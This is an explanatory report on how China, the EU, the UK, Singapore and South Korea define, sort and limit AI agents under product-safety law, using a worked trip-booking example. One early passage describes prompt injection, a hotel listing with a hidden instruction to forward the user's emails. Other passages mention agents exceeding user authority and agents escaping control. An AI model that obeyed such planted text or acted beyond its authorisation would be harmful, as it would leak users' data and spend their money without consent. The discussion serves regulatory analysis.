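# Product safety rules for AI agents: how governments define and limit what autonomous systems may do

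## What AI agents are and how product safety law works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools, software or machines, with limited human direction. Examples include a phone assistant that orders a taxi, a program that repairs a company's code overnight and, on a broad reading, a driverless car. Product safety law, which is much older, requires makers to keep dangerous goods off the market and to repair or withdraw any that reach it. Legislators wrote most of it for goods that are finished when they leave the factory. Regulators in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore are now working out how much of it applies to software that acts on its own. In May 2026, China issued a national policy devoted to agents.

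### From an instruction to a booked trip

Suppose a user in Paris asks an AI system to get them to a conference in Lyon from 9 to 11 June for under €700. A chatbot replies with text, perhaps suggesting a train and a hotel near the venue. The user still has to open the booking sites, fill in the forms and pay, so they have a chance to spot a bad suggestion before acting on it.

An agent with the same instruction goes on to make the booking. At its core there is usually a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model usable for many tasks, and around the model sits an ordinary program that connects it to tools. The model cannot open a website by itself. It writes out a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and the details to feed into it (search trains, Paris to Lyon, 9 June). The program carries out the request and passes the result back to the model as fresh text, and the model writes the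 next request. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. For the Lyon trip it might go like this:

1. The model breaks the instruction into parts: confirm the dates and venue, find a train, find a hotel, pay, report back.
2. It calls up the calendar and the mailbox, which hold the conference invitation and also a scan of the user's passport and a letter from a clinic.
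3. It queries a rail site and two hotel sites, reads the pages that come back and settles on a combination at €640.
4. It fills in the passenger's details and pays with a card that the user stored on the phone.
5. It files the tickets, writes the dates into the calendar and perhaps keeps a note for next time that this user likes aisle seats.

Most of these steps need a permission, which is a technical right to read data or perform an action. The mailbox is the obvious place for data to leak. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, so it often goes to the servers of the firm running the model. Nothing in the loop itself stops the agent from entering a passport number into a form on a hotel site that doesn't need it.

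The agent can most easily exceed its authority when it reads hotel pages or makes the payment. The user agreed to a trip under €700, but may not have agreed to cancellation insurance or a loyalty scheme with its own terms. Outsiders can also deliberately make the agent exceed its authority through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page, file or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A hotel listing, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to forward recent emails. *China's new AI rules*, an analysis by Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, reports that security researchers working on open-source agent software have found such attacks, along with stolen credentials and leaks of company data.

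An agent's errors become hard to reverse once it makes a payment. An agent booking a train trip can easily correct a wrong date while it is still searching, but once it has bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, the traveller depends on the railway's goodwill. Deleting files, emailing customers and submitting a form to a government office are also hard to undo. The longer the task, the more likely the agent is to have made a mistake before it reaches such a step. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole task has only about an 82% chance of being right (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). This calculation is crude because agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, but they can only fix mistakes in steps that can be undone.

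Chinese officials describe the danger in similar terms. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official at the internet regulator said the main risks were privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour, and that these arose from agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

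### The tools of product safety law

Product safety law starts with a safety requirement that states an outcome. For example, an electric kettle must not electrocute or scald people who use it in a normal or foreseeable way. Legislators leave details such as the thickness of the insulation to technical standards written by committees of manufacturers, test houses and officials. In many legal systems, a manufacturer may either follow the standard or achieve the same level of safety in another way.

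China has two classes of national standards. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, explains that standards with the prefix GB bind companies in the areas they cover, while GB/T standards are recommendations that regulators often refer to when judging compliance. A binding GB standard already covers the labelling of AI-generated content. For agents, China has seven national technical documents with less legal force, on how agents from different firms identify themselves, describe their abilities and find one another.

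Before a kettle goes on sale, its maker or an outside body must show that it meets legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. In Europe, a kettle maker may do this alone and sign a declaration. Medicines need pre-market approval, which means nobody may sell them until an authority has cleared them. In China, phones also need a network access approval.

Once people are using the kettle, the maker's duties shift to post-market monitoring, which means collecting safety information and acting on it. If the handle turns out to melt, the maker recalls the kettle, which means withdrawing or correcting a product already in use because it is unsafe or breaks the rules. A software recall may be a compulsory update or the loss of a function. Liability rules determine who pays if the kettle has burned someone. Under a fault-based rule, the injured person has to show that the maker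 was careless, while strict product liability requires only a defect and the harm it caused.

Chinese regulators have already applied many of these tools to one type of AI. In April 2026, five government bodies adopted rules for AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the requirements. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists before they list the app. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must restrict or suspend the service.

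### Why agents strain these tools

A test lab can examine ten kettles and learn a good deal about the rest, because the factory makes them all alike. An AI agent, however, can act differently each time it does the same task, because models commonly choose each next word partly at random and the websites they read change from hour to hour. Testers therefore have to estimate how often an agent fails, and they need many trials to find rare failures. If an agent completes a booking task 300 times without failing, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts its true failure rate below about 3/300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that handles a million bookings a day could still fail on as many as 10,000 of them. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of tasks and sites the testers tried.

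Updates cause a different problem, because an agent, unlike a kettle, can change after it passes its safety assessment. The provider, the organisation that develops the agent and puts it on the market under its name, can replace the underlying model overnight. A deployer, such as a travel company that offers the agent to its customers, can rewrite its standing instructions, and the user can connect a new tool. Any of these may change what the agent does, but requiring a fresh assessment each time would also delay security fixes. The companion rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026, title from a Japanese law firm's full translation), require a provider to repeat the assessment when new technology brings about a major change in the service. They do not define "major", so the provider and the local regulator must decide which changes qualify.

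The Lyon booking also involved several firms: a model developer, the agent's provider, a phone maker, the developer of the hotel search tool, the rail and hotel sites, and a card company. If the traveller ends up with the wrong ticket, any one of them may have caused the error, or it may have come from the way two of their systems worked together, and each firm has only its own part of the record.

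Whether an AI agent counts as a product is unsettled. In what Legal 500 calls China's first case about an AI hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service and judged the platform's liability by whether it was at fault. That case concerned inaccurate output, and a court might view an agent built into a phone or robot differently.

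Some people think this overstates the difficulty. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter article with a full translation of the May 2026 policy, reports that many Chinese experts believe people can impose hard limits from outside through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. Their argument concerns agents that escape control and gather resources, but it also applies to everyday products. A €700 card limit caps what the Lyon agent can spend on the card, however badly the model behaves, though it does not protect the passport scan.

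### China's Implementation Opinions

Until 2026, Chinese regulators governed AI agents only through rules written for other purposes. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project, found in October 2025 that agents still fell under the rules for data, cybersecurity, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The documents that mentioned agents directly were standards and specifications, generally non-binding, and reports from a government think tank. Chinese developers were well ahead of the regulators. Manus, an agent from a Wuhan start-up, had come out in March 2025 and drawn wide attention abroad.

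China's push for a dedicated policy on agents came from industrial planning. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's central government, published opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy. The opinions set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents followed on 8 May 2026 as a measure to carry out the programme.

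Three bodies issued them. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main AI regulator and runs the filing system for algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission supports AI infrastructure, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI innovation and industry. Neither the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles consumer protection, nor the Ministry of Public Security signed, although both had signed the companion rules a month earlier. The signatories suit the stated aims of technological innovation, better governance, a stronger industry and public welfare, with safety and controllability as a baseline.

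The document has 38 numbered points in four parts, between an unnumbered statement of principles and an unnumbered close on coordination.

| Part | Points | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1–4 | Basic research, developer tools, standards, an "intelligent internet" with registration and digital identities for agents |
| Security baselines | 5–14 | Ethics, decision authority, behavioural controls, security, supply chains, tiered governance, testing services, self-regulation, credit evaluation |
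| Applications | 15–33 | *Research:* research exploration, R&D assistance. *Industry:* manufacturing, energy and resources, transport, agriculture, finance. *Consumption:* devices and apps, culture and tourism, commercial services. *Welfare:* education, healthcare, human resources, information services. *Social governance:* government services, courts, public safety, cities, tendering |
| Ecosystem | 34–38 | Open-source projects, industry alliances, agent stores, pilot schemes, expansion abroad |

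By this count, ten points deal with control and 28 with getting agents built and used, though the division is rough. For example, point 2, which is listed among the foundations, includes tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour.

The points often promote and control the same product. Point 22 favours agents that, like the Lyon agent, shop, navigate and pay bills across apps and devices. Point 6 calls for sorting such an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The application areas also include credit approval, diagnosis and the review of evidence in court. For sensitive sectors, point 11 leaves regulators to decide which uses to allow and to apply filing, testing and recalls, with lighter rules for office work and entertainment.

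China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the text is meant for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and rollout. That would explain why so much of the text resembles a work programme.

### Legal force and the 15 July date

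The Implementation Opinions contain no penalties and no date of entry into force. Their typical verbs are "explore", "encourage", "support" and "improve". The closing part assigns the follow-up work to the three issuing bodies.

The form of the Opinions fits the same reading. Chinese law ranks its instruments: laws from the legislature, then administrative regulations from the State Council, then rules from individual departments. A department must issue its rules through an order signed by its head, according to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014). The companion measures were issued this way, as Order No. 21, but the Opinions were not. That makes them what The Regulatory Review's *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* (2019) calls regulatory documents, which fall outside the Legislation Law. Article 14 of the National People's Congress'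 *Administrative Penalty Law of The People's Republic Of China (2017 Amendment)* (2017) barred such documents from creating administrative penalties, and the legislature kept that bar when it revised the law in 2021.

Legal 500 classes the Opinions as a policy document and states that China has no dedicated regulatory rules for agents yet, but companies cannot safely ignore them. The Regulatory Review says that people in China generally consider regulatory documents binding, and officials who plan pilots or draft standards will work from this one. Older laws that carry penalties also already apply to agents. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a firm that neglects the existing AI and algorithm requirements risks fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), a shutdown order or the loss of its business licence. Point 11 of the Opinions relies on such laws when it mentions filing and recalls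 "in accordance with laws".

Of China's Implementation Opinions and companion measures, only the companion measures took effect on 15 July 2026, the date set by their Article 32. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, gave that date for both and called both binding regulations. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported only that the companion measures had taken effect. Digital Policy Alert lists those measures as adopted on 10 April and in force on 15 July, but its *China* entry for the Opinions records only their adoption on 8 May. Article 30 of the measures provides for fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or where a provider refuses to correct a violation, rising to 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

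The two texts cover different things, but they are easy to confuse because the Cyberspace Administration issued them within a month of each other. Zhao's analysis, for one, presents them together as developments of July 2026. Article 2 of the companion measures excludes work assistants, customer service and similar tools as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so the measures don't cover the agent that books the Lyon trip. A virtual companion that also did the shopping would probably be covered because of the companionship.

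Binding rules for agents may still come. On the day the Opinions appeared, the State Council released a legislative plan calling for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Legal 500, though no official draft of the law is public.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a national framework for agents in January 2026, before China published its own. *智能体规范应用与创新发展実施意見* (2026), a notice from the University of Hong Kong, describes Singapore's framework as bottom-up and China's list of priority sectors as top-down. The European Union relies on its general AI Act and product liability law, and the United Kingdom relies on product legislation and a statute for automated vehicles. Nair reports that the Congressional Research Service knew of no US federal guidance specifically on agentic AI as of 6 July 2026, which leaves the United States with general consumer product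 law and a voluntary framework for AI risk.

| Place | Instrument | Date | Issuing body | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Implementation Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies | No penalties; policy document |
| China | Interim Measures on human-like AI services | April 2026, in force 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies | Yes |
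| EU | AI Act | June 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Yes |
| EU | Product Liability Directive | October 2024 | European Parliament and Council | Yes, through national laws |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act | May 2024 | Parliament | Yes |
| UK | Product Regulation and Metrology Act | July 2025 | Parliament | Yes |
| US | Consumer Product Safety Act | October 1972 | Congress | Yes |
| US | AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | No |
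| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | January 2026 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | No |

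## How regulators define agents and sort them by risk

Regulators writing rules for AI agents have to decide which software counts as an agent and which agents need more than light supervision. Regulators in China, Singapore and the UK have each described agents in their own terms. The European Union's AI Act doesn't use the word and relies on a general definition of an AI system. So far the definitions have mattered less than the risk categories, because most of the heavier duties depend on the category.

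### Four definitions and a borderline case

China's Implementation Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The agent that booked the Lyon trip has all five: it reads the mailbox and hotel pages, remembers that its user likes aisle seats, chooses a train, reports back and pays. The Opinions don't specify how much of each capability a system needs, or whether four are enough. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the word for "autonomous" appears once, before the whole list, and the word for "and" joins the last two items. The natural reading is that an agent needs all five capabilities and uses them without step-by-step direction.

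Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act is much broader. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, states in its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Its working description, which it thinks most people accept, is that an agent takes in input from its environment, processes it and carries out actions that may affect that environment, such as calling a function in another program.

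Planning is central to Singapore's definition of agentic AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's agentic AI framework*, agentic systems can plan across several steps towards a set objective, using agents that plan and act independently to some degree.

In the United Kingdom, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) explores the subject without setting policy. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* describes the topic as autonomous systems that act on behalf of users rather than simply responding to them. Since the autumn the regulators have used a narrower phrase, "personal AI agents".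 DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explained how existing law applies to such agents, and in November DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market. The word "personal" defines the agents by whom they serve, which suits regulators who already have powers over how firms treat consumers and their data.

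A simple script shows how far these definitions differ. Suppose a company runs a nightly program that sends each of the day's customer emails to a model once, to be labeled "urgent" or "normal", and then moves the urgent ones to a separate folder. A programmer fixed every step in advance, and the model supplies only the labels.

| Definition | Main test | The email script | The Lyon booking agent |
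|---|---|---|---|
| China, Implementation Opinions | Five autonomous capabilities | Probably outside: it remembers nothing and follows fixed steps | Inside |
| EU, AI Act | Infers outputs from input, with some autonomy | Inside, as an AI system | Inside, as an AI system |
| EU, Commission's working description of an agent | Processes input and acts on its environment | Arguably inside, since a label moves an email | Inside |
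| Singapore, IMDA framework | Plans across several steps | Outside: the programmer did the planning | Inside |
| UK, "personal AI agents" | Acts on behalf of an individual user | Outside, since it serves the company | Inside |

The script would become an agent under Singapore's test if the programmer let the model choose whether to look up the customer's order, draft a reply or search the company's files, and kept calling it until it signalled that the job was finished. It might still not meet China's definition, which requires memory, unless the record stored during a single run counts as memory. This matters little while the Opinions carry no penalties. But if Chinese regulators later attach filing duties to the definition, a provider could try to avoid them by deleting the agent's records after every task.

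The EU definition avoids that problem by covering almost everything, which leaves the sorting to the risk categories. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, used the word "mainly" when she described how the Act applies to agents. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that her answer prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The Commission's guidance states only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it usually has an interface. Still, it's hard to think of an agent that falls outside the definition in Article 3(1), because acting on a website or a mailbox influences a virtual environment. A harder case is an agent that a user assembles from a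 free model, a free control program and a few tools, because no single firm has supplied the whole system.

### Sorting by field of use

Point 11 of the Implementation Opinions sorts agents by application and potential impact. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities share decisions on permitted uses, filing, testing and recalls with the relevant sector's regulator. A provider of a hospital agent may therefore have to find out whether its use is allowed before it considers test results.

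Office and entertainment agents need no such permission. Their providers assess their own compliance and report information to the authorities. Platforms police the agents they distribute, and industry bodies write rules for their members. The government's role is to improve the tools for evaluating and testing agents.

The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Point 3 supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which suggests that these sectors count as sensitive. Geopolitechs expects strict treatment for agents that control financial risk, diagnose patients, handle government approvals or assist courts. Many agents fall between the sensitive sectors and uses such as office work and entertainment. One example is a shopping agent that holds a user's card details, since few people would call shopping a sensitive sector.

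The EU's list is far more exact. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. An agent could do either while selling something. The next three levels are high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. An agent that deals with people or generates content falls under the transparency rules, and European Commission (2026) guidelines on those rules cover both agents and chatbots.

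A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within those eight areas count. The Commission can change the list by a formal legal act and must review it every year.

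In May 2026 the Commission issued a draft explanation of these rules for consultation, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading, but they show how the Commission expects providers to classify their products. A provider may exempt a system with a listed use if the system does one of four things:

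- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves work that a person has already finished
- compares past decisions to find patterns, without replacing the human assessment
- prepares material for a later assessment

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work.

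This exemption is harder to apply to agents because they chain small tasks together. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third writes a shortlist. The extraction step alone would probably be exempt. Under the European Commission's draft, however, a regulator assesses the whole chain if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so the provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work into harmless-looking modules. A step keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

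South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a list of fields. It classes AI systems as "high-impact" if they may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in one of the listed fields, which include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, public services, student assessment, and judgements about individuals such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add others by decree. A business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and may ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. Businesses with high-impact AI must manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records.

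### EU dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI days before they were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for most Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

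| Date | What applies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking duties for content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
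| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

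SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the EU's AI Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the Machinery Regulation. The Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI through that regulation.

High-risk systems already on the market before the cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. This rule could become contentious for agents, because providers update them constantly and will have an interest in calling each update minor.

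### Sorting by the capability of the model

A list of uses can miss fields in which a very capable model could do serious damage. The AI Act therefore has a separate tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means harm large enough to affect the whole EU market. Providers of these models must assess and reduce such risks whatever their customers use the models for.

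The tier rests partly on a computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

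6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the number of models above the threshold at more than 30 in May 2026.

Computation is easy to estimate early and doesn't depend on anyone's description of the product, but it is a poor measure of what an agent might do. A large model that only summarises email is above the threshold, while a small model with access to a company's bank account may be well below it. The Commission can also place a model in the tier on other grounds, and its page on agents says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Those criteria are more closely related to what makes agents risky. The duties still fall on the firm that supplies the model, which may not know that a customer has connected it to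 a bank account.

It is also somewhat unclear when these duties begin. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". He saw no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to a model still in testing, even if it has already interacted with real systems outside the lab. The Commission's reading fits the tier's purpose better, since an agent that breaks out of a test can do harm before anyone has sold it, but a provider could use the Act's wording to argue otherwise.

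### Sorting by the authority an agent holds

Regulators can also sort agents by what they have permission to do. An agent that can only read a mailbox seems less dangerous than one that can send messages from it, and an agent that can spend €10,000 seems more dangerous still. Point 6 of China's Implementation Opinions applies this idea to individual decisions, with three levels of decision authority. The Opinions don't connect those levels to the sectors in point 11, although the phrase "potential impacts" is broad enough for a regulator to do so.

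Singapore comes closest to combining authority and use. Its framework advises organisations to limit risk from the start by choosing suitable uses and restricting agents' powers, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

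Sorting agents by authority works well for those that can do many things, because an inspector can read a list of permissions without guessing what the user will ask for. It works badly when the harm comes from a judgement. An agent that reads and ranks job applications needs almost no permissions, but it may decide who gets an interview.

The EU largely classifies systems as high-risk by their use rather than by how much authority they have. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system has a listed use. An agent that sends rejection letters itself is in the same category as one that gives a manager a ranked list. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could remove a system from the category by promising oversight. Human involvement can matter only in borderline cases, as evidence that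 the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

### When an agent has no single use

The main difficulty with sorting agents by intended use is that a provider, unlike the maker of a kettle, may be unable to name a single purpose. An office agent, for example, is sold on its ability to do whatever the customer asks. The problem is worst in the EU, where the high-risk category depends on the purpose the provider intends. Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, regulators find that purpose in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents.

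Under the European Commission's draft, if providers present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring providers and deployers of ordinary chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. A provider of a broadly applicable system would then have to either meet those rules for the whole product or rule out hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and other high-risk uses in all its marketing material.

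Defenders of use-based rules can reply that duties can attach when a deployer chooses a use for an agent, so nobody needs to know all its uses in advance. An employer that decides to screen applicants knows the job and who has applied, while the provider knows neither. A firm that only wants its email summarised avoids the cost of rules written for recruitment. EU law already works partly this way. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations.

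This reply works for organisations that make deliberate decisions, but Article 25 weakens it. The original provider normally has to give the new one information and technical access. Article 25(2) lifts the duty to hand over documentation if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excludes hiring can therefore keep its documents, and the employer must prove the safety of a model that it didn't build and can't inspect.

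Sometimes an agent's use changes without anyone deliberately choosing the new use. An employee can change it with one typed sentence, without legal review, or ask the agent to "deal with everything in my inbox" when the inbox contains three job applications. If the agent ranks the applicants without being told to, it is hard to say that the deployer chose that use. Providers could reduce the problem by making the agent refuse to rank applicants unless an administrator has switched that function on. This built-in limit would also be much better evidence of intended purpose than a disclaimer.

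China's approach depends less on the provider's paperwork because regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors. But providers must wait for each regulator to decide, and a provider whose agent works in ten fields may have to follow rules from ten regulators.

### One office agent under three sets of rules

Suppose a haulage company subscribes to an office agent that can read its mailboxes and write documents. Staff use it to summarise email for some months. Then the personnel manager asks it to read 400 applications for driving jobs and list the best 20. The model, tools and permissions stay the same.

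Summarising ordinary email is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The provider must still follow the transparency rules where they apply, and the developer of the underlying model has its own duties. If the Commission keeps its draft reading, whether the product as a whole stays outside the high-risk category will depend on how clearly the provider has excluded uses such as recruitment.

The request for a shortlist is squarely within Annex III, which covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It makes no difference that the manager reads the list and picks the drivers herself. In the European Commission's draft, an evaluation need only appreciably influence the process, and a tool that produces a "top 5" for recruiters is one of the examples of a high-risk system. Several neighbouring tasks would be exempt:

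- organising the information in CVs into a searchable database
- checking a professional accreditation against an official register
- scheduling interviews
- acknowledging applications by email

An agent that an applicant uses to rank vacancies for herself also falls outside this use case, because the employer does not control it. Matching people to jobs can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on who runs the agent.

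What the provider wrote about the agent's uses determines which company has the main obligations. If the provider marketed the agent for all office work without excluding recruitment, it has supplied a high-risk system and the haulage company is the deployer. If the provider clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the haulage company has changed the agent's purpose and may take on the provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment. Neither company has to meet the high-risk requirements before 2 December 2027, but EU data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply.

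In China, summarising email is office work, so the lighter rules in point 11 fit it: self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. The shortlist is harder to place because the Implementation Opinions promote agents in human resources but don't state whether recruitment is sensitive. If regulators decide that it is, they can determine whether to permit screening and can apply filing, testing and recalls. Until then, screening may not change how the agent is treated under point 11. Point 6 reserves the final decision for the user, but here the user is the haulage company, and the Opinions give applicants no corresponding right. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives applicants some protection, because it lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a machine alone made it. An applicant could have trouble using that right if a manager read the list before deciding.

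Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the email summaries are not high-impact, though the provider must tell users in advance that the service relies on generative AI. The Act lists hiring among the judgements that can make a system high-impact. A provider that sells the agent for screening applicants would have to check its status and, if the system is high-impact, meet the duties on risk management, explanation and human supervision. The haulage company's position differs from its position in the EU because the Korean Act places these duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, and treats those who receive the product as users. On a natural reading, a company that uses a purchased email agent to screen its own applicants remains a user. Since the provider never offered the agent for hiring, the new use could leave nobody with the high-impact duties.

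## Which actions an agent may take without asking

An agent that books a trip or ranks job applicants takes dozens of small steps and would be useless if it asked permission for each one. Regulators therefore want agents to ask for approval only at some steps. China's Implementation Opinions name three kinds of decision but don't specify which actions belong to each. Singapore gives more practical advice, and EU law focuses on whether a person can understand and stop the system. All three approaches rely to some extent on people reading requests before approving them, and there is good reason to doubt that people usually do.

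### Point 6 of the Implementation Opinions

Point 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. It calls for clear boundaries between them and clear permissions for each. In Geopolitechs's translation, users also keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

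Point 6 doesn't list which actions belong in each of the three classes or give a test for sorting them, such as a spending threshold or whether an action is reversible. It also doesn't specify whether a ministry, a standards committee or each provider should draw the boundaries. Geopolitechs can only raise the practical cases as questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans.

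The agent that booked the Lyon trip could probably search timetables without asking and would probably need authorisation to pay, while perhaps only the user should accept the terms of a loyalty scheme. However, point 6 does not rule out a provider letting its agent join loyalty schemes with the user's authorisation.

The user's final say slightly limits what an agent may do without asking, because users only have the final say over something the agent did alone if they can still cancel or undo it. On this reading, an agent should never buy a non-refundable ticket without asking. The Opinions don't state this conclusion, and a provider could reply that users had their final say when they switched the agent on.

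That reply depends on what counts as authorisation. In *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, an opinion piece on who may authorise an agent, Ji (2026) gives the example of a user who describes a task closely, telling an agent to look up the next morning's flights from Beijing to Hangzhou and book a window seat. Ji wants the user's authorisation to be the main legal basis for agents' actions, but concedes that a single general consent may not match what a later task involves, and that it could be hard to prove in a dispute what the user agreed to.

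Landry Signé of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued in an article that appeared in Chinese in October 2026 that very fine-grained authorisation cancels out the efficiency of using an agent. Very broad authorisation, he argued, lets the agent reach its goal in ways nobody expected. He thinks human confirmation reduces the risk but doesn't prevent the agent from acting unexpectedly within the limits of what the user has authorised.

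### A table that isn't in the policy

Several websites have filled the gap with a table of three levels, with examples, which they attribute to the Opinions. One version lists a ban on automating financial trading, but the official text contains no such ban.

An account by AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, is probably close to the origin of the error. It describes Tier 1 as "user-only" decisions and claims that the framework reserves this tier for actions that are irreversible, exceed a financial threshold or disclose personal data to third parties. Point 6 contains none of these criteria. AlgeriaTech gives wire transfers, signing contracts and exporting data as typical examples, but also says the agent may carry out such actions once a person actively confirms them, which sounds more like authorisation than a decision reserved for the user. A reader who saw only "user-only" next to "wire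 transfers" could easily conclude that China had banned automated transfers.

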